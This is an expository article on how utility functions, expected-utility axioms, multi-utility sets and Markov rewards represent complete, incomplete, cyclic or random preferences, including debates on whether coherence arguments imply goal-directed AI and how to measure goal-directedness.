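# Representing stochastic, intransitive or incomplete preferences in AI agents

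## Preferences, choices and what a utility function represents

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and preferences bear on its choices. In its standard model, which economists and many AI researchers share, an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and takes the action whose utility is highest on average. The model fits only agents whose preferences have a certain structure and whose choices follow from those preferences. Some agents leave certain options unranked, some prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and some choose differently when they face the same options twice, as a language model can when it samples its answers. To describe such agents, theorists have had to change the model or replace the single utility function.

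AI researchers apply the standard model to both people and AI systems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual methods for teaching a system what people want treat human choices as approximately maximising a utility or reward function. Alignment researchers have also traditionally assumed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

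### Ranking options and numbering them

An agent's preference relation specifies, for any options A and B, whether the agent ranks A at least as high as B, which is usually written A ≽ B. If only A ≽ B holds, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If only B ≽ A holds, it strictly prefers B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. If neither holds, A and B are incomparable for that agent.

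Preferences are complete if no pair is incomparable. They are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C always imply A ≽ C. If ≽ ("at least as high") is transitive, so is strict preference (≻). Suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Then A ≽ C. If C ≽ A also held, then B ≽ C and C ≽ A would imply B ≽ A, which contradicts A ≻ B. So A ≻ C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to show how to turn such a ranking into numbers. An agent ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. One way to number each city is to count the cities ranked no higher than it, including itself. Amsterdam gets 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3, so a higher number means the agent prefers that city more.

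The same count works for any finite set, even with ties. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A ranks at least as high as every option that B does, so A's count is at least as large as B's. If A ≽ B fails, then B ≻ A by completeness, and B's count is larger because it includes everything in A's count plus B itself. If u is this count, then u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B, which is what it means for a utility function u to represent a preference relation. Conversely, numbers are completely and transitively ordered, so no utility function can represent incomplete or intransitive preferences.

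Economists call a utility function ordinal when any numbers in the same order would represent the agent equally well. For three ranked options, 0, 0.1 and 500 work as well as 1, 2 and 3. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with a woman called Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. She then numbers the rows, so each number shows only an option's place on her list.

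When the set of options is infinite, completeness and transitivity are not enough to guarantee that a utility function can represent a ranking. Helen, a car buyer in the same chapter, ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties. If both qualities vary continuously, her ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it.

### Lotteries and expected utility

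When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking of them is not enough to choose between options. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it depends on the distances between those utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, which keep the same order, leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

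In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for differences in utility to be meaningful. The agent compares lotteries, which yield prizes with stated probabilities. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. Four axioms constrain the agent's preferences over all such lotteries.

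| Axiom | Requirement, for all lotteries A, B and C | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Leaving any two lotteries unranked |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Ranking A at least as high as B, and B as C, but not A as C |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C | Treating a prize as so good or so bad that no probability of it, however small, could balance a lesser difference |
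| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every p above 0 | Letting a part that two lotteries share affect how they rank |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the prizes. That function is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, like a temperature scale.

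The three cities show how the numbers are derived. Suppose the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) must be 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This also determines choices the agent has never faced. For example, the first option might be an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and the second a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. By independence, we can replace Bangkok in the first option with the lottery the agent finds equally good. The first option is then equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so the agent must prefer the second. Using a different scale doesn't change this preference. If u(Amsterdam) = 1 and u(Cardiff) = 5, then u(Bangkok) = 4, and the two options have expected utilities of 2.5 and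 2.6.

Continuity and independence both have critics. Many people think they would not accept any chance of death, however small, to gain $10. Continuity rules this out if they prefer gaining $10 to gaining nothing, and gaining nothing to dying. The standard reply is that the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of his case, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays $2,500 with probability 0.33, $2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01. Many take the certain $2,400. If a 0.66 chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, the choice is between a 0.34 chance of $2,400 and a 0.33 chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. With u($0)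 set at 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function over the prizes can make both choices maximise expected utility. Yet these people may rank all four lotteries completely and transitively, in which case an ordinal utility function over the lotteries still represents their preferences.

### Behaving as if

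A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, the agent behaves as if it maximised a utility function. The agent need not contain the function, compute it or care about it. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Jill takes a banana rather than an apple because she prefers the banana. The banana's higher utility represents that preference and is not a further reason for her choice.

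The same point applies to machines. One simple program stores a utility for each of the three cities and picks the available city with the highest utility. Another stores three rules: choose Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Cardiff over Amsterdam. The two programs always make the same choices, so the same utility functions represent both, even though the second program contains no utilities.

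The gap is wider for agents that act on uncertain beliefs. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences that meet a longer list of axioms. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on expected utility explains, any agent that can be represented as maximising expected utility with well-behaved probabilities can also be represented as failing to maximise it, with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Preferences alone do not determine which description is correct. The claim that the agent really has the first set of beliefs and utilities needs a further premise, and philosophers dispute every version proposed so far.

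### Preferences and the choices they produce

So far we have treated a preference as whatever is in the agent's record, but there are two accounts of what that record represents. On the psychological account, preferences are states of the agent, such as judgments about which option is better, and they combine with beliefs to produce choices. On the revealed-preference account, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, preferences are defined by choices, without reference to mental states. An agent that takes X when it could have had Y thereby ranks X at least as high as Y.

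The textbook chapter's main objection to revealed preference is that choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and drinks poison, although he could still have eloped with her. Judging by his choice alone, we would conclude that he preferred death to eloping. Preferences could be defined by hypothetical choices instead of actual ones, but the theory would then no longer rely only on observed behaviour, and one would still have to specify what the agent believes about its options.

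According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), some defenders of the psychological account hold that only humans and perhaps higher animals have preferences, and that a machine merely behaves in ways that fit a preference relation. Functionalists take a middle position and identify a preference by its role in weighing options and producing action. On this view, we can speak of an AI agent's preferences, as dispositions that hold across many situations, without first deciding whether it has a mind.

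The choice between these accounts matters most for completeness. Suppose an agent must take either X or Y. If taking X counts as ranking it at least as high as Y, the agent ranks the pair whatever it does, so completeness holds by definition. If it takes X one day and Y the next, it counts as indifferent, but an agent with no view about X and Y would choose the same way. An observer therefore cannot distinguish incomparability from indifference using choices from a single pair. The observer needs further choices, for example after adding a small bonus to X to see whether the agent then consistently chooses it. On the view that preferences are judgments, an agent can fail to rank X and Y, and many who hold this view deny that rationality requires it to rank them.

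### Menus, choice functions and choice probabilities

Theorists use separate terms for choices to keep them distinct from preferences. A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A choice function assigns to each menu a non-empty subset of its options, namely those the agent does not rule out. If the subset contains several options, the function does not specify which one the agent will take.

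Preferences can generate a choice function in more than one way. One rule selects the best options, which the agent ranks at least as high as everything else on the menu. Another selects the undominated options, meaning those for which the menu contains nothing the agent strictly prefers. The two rules always agree when preferences are complete, but they can select different options when preferences are incomplete, because an option may be undominated without being best.

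When choices from the same menu vary, a choice function is too coarse, and choice probabilities replace it. In the notation of *A Random Rule Model* (2026), p(i | A) is the probability of choosing option i from menu A, and the probabilities within a menu add up to 1. If an agent always takes the same option from a given menu, every probability is 0 or 1. The interpretation of these probabilities depends on whose choices they describe. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) separates two sources of random choice: a population whose members have different preferences, and one agent that chooses differently when it faces the same problem again. In a population where 60 per cent of people pick tea, for example, each person may still choose consistently.

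### Three agents that do not fit

A program with incomplete preferences compares aid projects by how many people they teach to read and how many they help to reach the age of sixty. It ranks one project at least as high as another only if the project does at least as well on both counts. Project X teaches two people to read and project Y helps two people to reach sixty, so the program ranks neither at least as high as the other. Now let X⁺ teach three people to read. The program strictly prefers X⁺ to X, but X⁺ and Y are still incomparable. If it had been indifferent between X and Y, it would prefer X⁺ to Y. On the menu {X, Y}, no option is best and both are undominated. A single utility function cannot represent these preferences, because it would have to place X above, below or level with Y.

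The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes an agent with cyclic preferences over three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and she finds the other balls equal. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. A utility function would need u(1) > u(2) > u(3) > u(1), which is impossible. When all three boxes are on offer, each loses to another, so none is best or even undominated, and her pairwise preferences don't indicate which she will take. They may also expose her to a money pump, a series of trades that she accepts one by one but that leaves her worse off than when she started.

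Machine-learning researchers often model people with a rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the best one. Suppose β is 2 and the utilities are those from the lottery example, 0 for Amsterdam, 3/4 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff. Given all three options, the agent picks Cardiff about 57 per cent of the time, Bangkok 35 per cent and Amsterdam 8 per cent. Given only Bangkok and Cardiff, it picks Cardiff about 62 per cent of the time and Bangkok 38 per cent. The agent has a utility function that ranks the options completely and transitively, but the function does not determine which option it picks each time.

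## Whether every agent can be described as maximising some utility function

A utility function over the options alone cannot fully describe any of these three agents. But if the function can depend on everything that happens to an agent and everything the agent does, then any agent that doesn't choose at random can be described as maximising some utility function.

### A function built to fit the behaviour

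A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does next, given its history. A policy is deterministic if it always gives the same action after the same history. We can build a utility function for any deterministic policy by assigning 1 to every full history the policy can produce and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the maximum. An agent that departs from it in any situation that can arise has some chance of getting 0, so its expected utility is lower.

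Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. These trips form a cycle, so no utility function over cities and money explains all three. A utility function over histories can explain them by assigning 1 to the history in which the traveller makes this round trip and loses $150, and 0 to all others.

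An agent with cyclic preferences can also be described as maximising utility if the utility of an option may depend on the menu it appears in. The woman with the ornaments takes box 1 from {1, 2}, box 2 from {2, 3} and box 3 from {3, 1}. If each box has utility 1 on the menu where she takes it and 0 on the menu where she does not, she maximises utility on every menu. Box 1, for example, has utility 1 when the alternative is box 2 and 0 when the alternative is box 3. The earlier result that no utility function represents a cycle still holds, because it concerns functions of the boxes alone.

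A utility function over both options and menus has the drawback that it rules out no pattern of choices. With three options, an agent that takes exactly one option each time can choose from the three pairs and the full menu in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. A utility function over the options alone, without ties, allows only 6 of these, while one over options and menus allows all 24.

A utility function that fits an agent's choices can misdescribe the agent if its preferences are incomplete. The program that leaves aid projects X and Y unranked must still choose one of them if it has to act. Suppose it always chooses Y over X, Y over the improved project X⁺, and X⁺ over X. Utilities of 3 for Y, 2 for X⁺ and 1 for X fit all of these choices, but they rank Y above X⁺, which the program does not.

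### Why the construction fails for random policies

Suppose an agent takes A with probability q and B otherwise. Its expected utility is q × u(A) + (1 − q) × u(B), which is a weighted average and so can't exceed the larger of the two utilities. The best value of q is 1 if u(A) is larger and 0 if u(B) is larger. If the utilities are equal, every value of q is equally good. An agent that takes A 70 per cent of the time therefore maximises expected utility only if u(A) = u(B), and in that case the 70 per cent can't be recovered from the utility function.

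Defining utility over whole histories can't make a random policy the only optimal one. A random policy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic policies, and its expected utility is the weighted average of theirs, so at least one deterministic policy does as well or better. If we assign utility 1 to every history that a random policy can produce, then any policy that uses the same actions with different probabilities also gets 1. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no reward function of the kind standard in machine learning makes playing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy.

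A program's random choices often come from a pseudorandom number generator. If we count the generator's output as part of the history, the program is deterministic and the original construction works. But the resulting utility function assigns high utility to, for example, playing paper after the number 0.41. Keeping the probabilities requires another kind of representation, such as a random utility model, which draws a new ranking for each choice, or a utility function that assigns high utility to the act of randomising.

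### What follows for predictions about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that strong optimisation removes behaviour that is plainly worse than an available alternative, so very capable agents should look to us like expected utility maximisers. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion is too weak to support the usual worries about AI risk. A robot that only twitches maximises the expected value of a utility function that assigns 1 to its twitching histories, yet it has no apparent goal and no reason to gather resources. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which cites Shah, makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rate that history above every other.

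Shah argued that evidence for goals in AI systems must come from somewhere other than the theorems, such as how developers train the systems and what they want from them. He did not claim that AI systems will lack goals. Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that competition and the incentives on agents and their makers push systems towards coherence, and so towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. This claim about which systems people will end up with may well be right, but it goes beyond what the theorems establish.

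An obvious repair is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. The traveller's circle then counts as incoherent, provided she could have stayed where she was. Ngo agreed with Shah's conclusion and raised several problems for this repair. No theorem requires an agent to care about states rather than histories, and some ordinary goals are about histories. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years, and there may be no single moment that contains a record of whether she succeeded. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

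Exact states also never recur. The traveller returns to San Francisco older and with memories of the trip. If those differences count, she has not returned to the same outcome, and no series of choices can show that she is incoherent. We can call her incoherent only if we ignore such differences, and the axioms of expected utility don't specify which ones to ignore. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor guide to real behaviour and that it is better to ask how goal-directed a system is. He later said he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for histories, were useful, but he still stood by the broad argument.

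### Rewards that depend only on the current state and action

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually adopts a strict version of this repair. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action and receives a number, its reward. A reward function is Markov if this number depends only on the current step. The agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that maximising such a sum can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes.

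*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of histories. It proves that under each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down, and no Markov reward function ranks all four above every other policy.

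A smaller example from the same paper has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent visits each state once whatever it does, with no discounting. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for actions 1 and 2 in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in the second. Taking action 1 and then action 2 must earn more than taking action 1 twice, so x₁ + y₂ > x₁ + y₁, which means y₂ > y₁. Taking action 2 and then action 1 must earn more than taking action 2 twice, so x₂ + y₁ > x₂ + y₂, which means y₁ > y₂. No rewards satisfy both conditions. But if the second state includes a record of the first action, the designer can reward the agent for switching actions. Whether a suitable reward function exists therefore depends on how much detail the states include.

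Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward function or establishes that none exists. They applied it to randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. A task may also have a reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. Using several rewards at once removes much of this limitation. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it.

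*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions on histories. If that relation satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function over histories represents it. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility that the step brings, so the reward hypothesis holds. But this reward may depend on the entire past. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which the paper calls temporal γ-indifference.

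The axiom concerns what happens when the same first step t precedes two possible futures, A and B. Write t·A for the step followed by A. For each step there must be a number γ between 0 and 1 such that the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A

If we set their expected utilities equal and multiply by 1 + γ, we get u(t·A) + γu(B) = u(t·B) + γu(A), which rearranges to u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(u(A) − u(B)). Adding the same first step to two futures can therefore shrink the difference between their utilities or remove it, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward r and a discount γ represent them, with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h.

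The task with two states violates the fifth axiom. After action 1, the agent should prefer a future with action 2, and after action 2 it should prefer a future with action 1, so the first step reverses the preference. Certain attitudes to risk have the same effect. In another of their examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received so that its total is always 1, and to do that it must remember the first payment.

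The original four axioms also exclude some goals, even when utility may depend on whole histories. The triviality construction only has to reproduce one policy, whereas Bowling and colleagues require a function that reproduces every comparison between distributions. They show that goals with a limit on some average can violate independence. For example, suppose a taxi should be as fast as possible while keeping its expected risk at or below 1. Plan A has speed 1 and risk 1, and plan B has speed 3 and risk 2, so the taxi must prefer A. If each plan is then mixed equally with staying parked, which has speed 0 and risk 0, the taxi must prefer the mixture with B, because it is faster and its expected risk is only 1.

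### Measuring how well a utility function predicts behaviour

A utility function with few inputs can make predictions that the triviality construction can't. Suppose an agent has 20 options and we see it choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and so on down to the last. If a utility function over the options explains its choices, we can predict the other 171 pairwise choices from those 19. We can't predict any of them if the function may assign different utilities on every menu. So we can accept that every agent maximises some utility function and still describe a particular agent with a simple one, judging it by how much of the agent's behaviour it predicts.

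One approach, published by Laurent Orseau and colleagues in 2018, calculates the probability that a system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a mere device, and gives simpler utility functions a higher prior probability. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that its tests used only small grid worlds.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a score for how well a utility function predicts a policy. For each level of success an agent could have, they find the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these are the Boltzmann policies described earlier, one for each value of β. The score is the accuracy of whichever of these policies best predicts the observed behaviour, minus the accuracy of guessing at random. Accuracy here is the average logarithm of the probability assigned to each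 action.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction scores −0.50 and random guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. β captures the probability of each choice, which expected utility alone does not. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the measure treats avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as seeking it.

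The triviality problem returns if utility may depend on the agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would reveal little. They instead let utility depend only on other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. An alternative is to penalise complicated utility functions.

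They tested the measure on a grid where an agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Scores fell towards zero as the agent acted at random more often. When the researchers enlarged the goal area, the score for the true reward function fell, because reaching the goal was now weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when they searched over many utility functions. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function with a narrower goal predicted this well. The best-fitting utility function may therefore differ from the one the designer supplied. Scores also depend on which situations arise, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early choice leads them to different parts of the environment.

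Xu and Rivera use a measure that is easier to compute. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimising a randomly drawn reward function than from a less goal-directed process, such as picking a policy at random. In one version, only a few states carry reward, so doing well requires planning ahead. They trained classifiers to tell optimised policies from less goal-directed ones in 10,000 small environments. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimised policies tended not to do.

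They then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring it either on one randomly chosen token (a piece of text) per sequence or on every token. A classifier that read the model's internal activations could largely distinguish the two kinds of training, even on a different set of problems. This is weak evidence about goals, because the classifier's labels recorded how the researchers had trained each model, and it could learn to recognise traces of single-token training whether or not the model was pursuing a goal.

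## Incomplete preferences and sets of utility functions

Theorists have two main ways to describe an agent that leaves some pairs of options unranked. They can use a single utility function, which doesn't show which pairs are unranked, or a set of utility functions that rank those pairs differently.

### Testing for incomparability

A student of Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home to look after his elderly mother. He found neither option better. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the small-improvement test to show that the options need not have been equal either.

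Let A be joining and B staying, and let A⁺ be joining and contributing slightly more to the fight, so that A⁺ ≻ A. If the student were indifferent between A and B, the transitivity of ≽ would require him to prefer A⁺ to B. But we can easily imagine that the small improvement leaves him as torn as before, and in that case A and B are incomparable for him.

The test works the same way on an agent with two objectives. Suppose an agent buying fruit values an apple at between one and two oranges, with no view on the exact rate. It prefers one bundle to another only if the bundle is worth more at every rate in that range. Three apples and four oranges are worth 7 oranges at the lowest rate and 10 at the highest, while one apple and seven oranges are worth 8 and 9, so the agent prefers neither bundle. Adding half an orange to the first bundle raises its values to 7.5 and 10.5, and the agent still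 has no preference. Adding two oranges instead raises them to 9 and 12, and the agent prefers the improved bundle.

If an agent prefers the improved option, we can't conclude that the original options were equal, because the improvement may have been too large. The test can also suggest that preferences are incomplete when they aren't, because it assumes transitivity. Suppose someone likes sweeter tea but only notices differences of more than a gram of sugar. She is indifferent between cups with 10 and 10.7 grams, and between cups with 10.7 and 11.4 grams, but she prefers 11.4 grams to 10. If the 11.4-gram cup is the improved version of the 10-gram cup, the test implies that she can't compare the 10-gram and 10.7-gram cups, because she doesn't prefer 11.4 grams to 10.7, but she can compare all three.

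The test also doesn't rule out ignorance. If the student thought that one option was better but didn't know which, he still wouldn't know after a small improvement to A. Wang argues that ignorance isn't what makes the choice hard, because the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. According to Wang, most philosophers who work on such cases agree, but a minority, called epistemicists, think that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better.

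Another possible explanation, defended by the philosopher John Broome, is vagueness. If A and B are incomparable, "A is better than B" is false, whereas if "better" is vague in this case, the sentence may be neither true nor false, like "he is bald" when said of a man with thinning hair. On one common account, a vague claim is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making its words precise. A set of utility functions can therefore model vagueness as well as incomparability, with each function representing one way of making "better" precise.

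The philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose model Wang adopts, call two options incomparable if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second. They compare an undecided person to a jury in which each member has one of the permissible rankings.

### What a single function can still do

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, adapted von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to agents with incomplete preferences. He used a single utility function that assigns a higher number to one option than another if the agent strictly prefers it, and equal numbers if the agent is indifferent. Incomparable options can get any numbers consistent with these rules. We can call this a one-way utility function, since the agent's preferences determine the order of the numbers, but we can't tell from the numbers whether two options are comparable.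 Economists call it a Richter-Peleg representation, after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, who extended the idea beyond lotteries.

The program from earlier prefers aid project X⁺, which teaches three people to read, to X, which teaches two, but ranks neither against Y, which helps two people to reach sixty. If we add up the people each project helps, X and Y get 2 and X⁺ gets 3. If we count each person who reaches sixty as two, X gets 2, X⁺ gets 3 and Y gets 4. Both functions are one-way utilities for the same program, but only the second gives Y a higher value than X⁺. As Gorno and Monteiro (2025) point out in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, when two options have equal values, we can't tell from the function whether the agent is indifferent between them or finds them incomparable.

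A one-way function is still useful for making decisions, because an option with the highest value on a menu is always undominated. Any option the agent strictly preferred would have a higher value. But maximising one function may miss some undominated options. Gorno and Monteiro prove that if an agent with transitive preferences has any one-way function, then for each menu it has one whose maximisers are exactly the undominated options. The function may have to change with the menu. In the aid program example, X and Y are both maximisers on {X, Y} only if they have equal values, and the same is true of X⁺ and Y on {X⁺, Y}. No one-way function can meet both conditions, because it must give X⁺ a higher value than X.

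When an agent has finitely or countably many options, Gorno and Monteiro show that a one-way function exists if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy strong acyclicity. This condition requires that if a chain of "at least as high as" rankings leads back to where it started, the agent is indifferent at every step. It doesn't require full transitivity. An agent may rank a above b and b above c without ranking a against c, for example because nobody has asked it to compare them, and the values 2, 1 and 0 are consistent with all its rankings. The tea drinker violates the condition because her two indifferences would require all three cups to have the same value, but she prefers the sweetest cup to the least sweet.

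Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, keep one utility function u and add a second function σ that measures vagueness. The agent prefers a to b exactly when u(a) exceeds u(b) by more than σ(a, b). For the aid program, we can let u be the total number of people helped and set σ to 0 between X⁺ and X, and to 1 between Y and either of them. Then the agent prefers X⁺ to X, since 3 > 2 + 0, but not to Y, since 3 is not greater than 2 + 1. The second function shows which pairs the agent doesn't rank strictly, but the model doesn't distinguish indifference from incomparability.

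Manzini and Mariotti also let the agent keep its options open instead of choosing. They suggest that an agent that wants to postpone choosing between a and b reveals that it can't compare them, which a forced choice would hide from an observer. But an agent that can't compare two options may still not want to postpone. In their example, a man planning a first date can't decide between a cheap and an expensive dinner, but he would rather settle on either than spend the film worrying about it.

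Defining incomparability as postponement also creates a formal problem. Together with the other axioms, this definition implies that whenever a ≻ b and c ≻ d, the agent also prefers a to d or c to b. The aid program breaks this rule. If Y⁺ helps three people to reach sixty, the program prefers X⁺ to X and Y⁺ to Y, but it doesn't prefer X⁺ to Y or Y⁺ to X. An agent with two separate objectives therefore can't satisfy all the axioms.

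### Sets of utility functions

A multi-utility representation keeps all the information about preferences that a one-way function loses. It is a set U of utility functions such that x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U. If every function gives x and y the same value, the agent is indifferent between them. If some function ranks x higher and none ranks y higher, the agent strictly prefers x. If one function ranks x higher and another ranks y higher, x and y are incomparable. For the aid program, we need only two functions: the number of people who learn to read and the number who reach sixty.

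*Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) studies when a list of utilities can represent preferences that are "not too incomplete". *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011) finds that the conditions are surprisingly weak if the set of functions may be infinite. In fact, any transitive preference relation has a multi-utility representation if the agent ranks each option at least as high as itself (*Partial representations of orderings*, 2024).

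To prove this, define for each option z a function that gives an option the value 1 if the agent ranks it at least as high as z, and 0 otherwise. Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, x ranks at least as high as everything that y does, so no function gives y a higher value than x. Conversely, suppose no function gives y a higher value than x. The function for y gives y the value 1, so it must also give x the value 1, which means x ≽ y.

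This construction uses as many functions as there are options, so it is little more informative than a full list of the agent's rankings. A representation is informative when it is small, like the two functions for the aid program. Evren and Ok found that the conditions are restrictive only when the set of functions has to be finite.

### Extending the representation to lotteries

In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved an expected-utility version of this result. Leonetti (2022) sets it out in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*. If there are finitely many prizes, the following two claims are equivalent:

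- The agent's preferences over lotteries are reflexive (each lottery ranks at least as high as itself), transitive, independent and continuous.
- There is a set U of utility functions on the prizes such that p ≽ q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q under every function in U.

Independence is the same axiom as before. Continuity now means that if pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences of lotteries converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.

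Suppose an agent ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, but has no settled view on how much better Cardiff is than Bangkok. Both utility functions assign 1 to Cardiff and 0 to Amsterdam, but u₁ assigns 3/4 to Bangkok and u₂ assigns 1/4.

| Lottery | Expected utility under u₁ | Expected utility under u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| P: Bangkok for certain | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Q: 50% Cardiff, 50% Amsterdam | 0.50 | 0.50 |
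| R: 60% Cardiff, 40% Amsterdam | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both functions rank R above Q, so the agent strictly prefers R. They disagree about P and Q, and also about P and R. R is therefore slightly better than Q but not better than P, which shows that P and Q are incomparable rather than equal. The agent prefers the lottery to Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is at least 75 per cent, and prefers Bangkok if the chance is 25 per cent or less. In between, it has no preference. It isn't indifferent at any probability of Cardiff, so it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, though not the one that Dubra and colleagues use.

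The theorem holds because independence makes preferences depend only on the differences between lotteries. Swapping P for R, for example, adds 60 percentage points to the chance of Cardiff and 40 to the chance of Amsterdam, and removes 100 from Bangkok. If the agent welcomes a change, it also welcomes the same change at half the size, and if it welcomes two changes, it welcomes their sum. The welcome changes therefore form a convex cone. Each utility function separates the changes that lower expected utility from those that don't, and the welcome changes are those that don't lower it under any function in U. If preferences are complete, one function is enough to separate the welcome changes from the rest.

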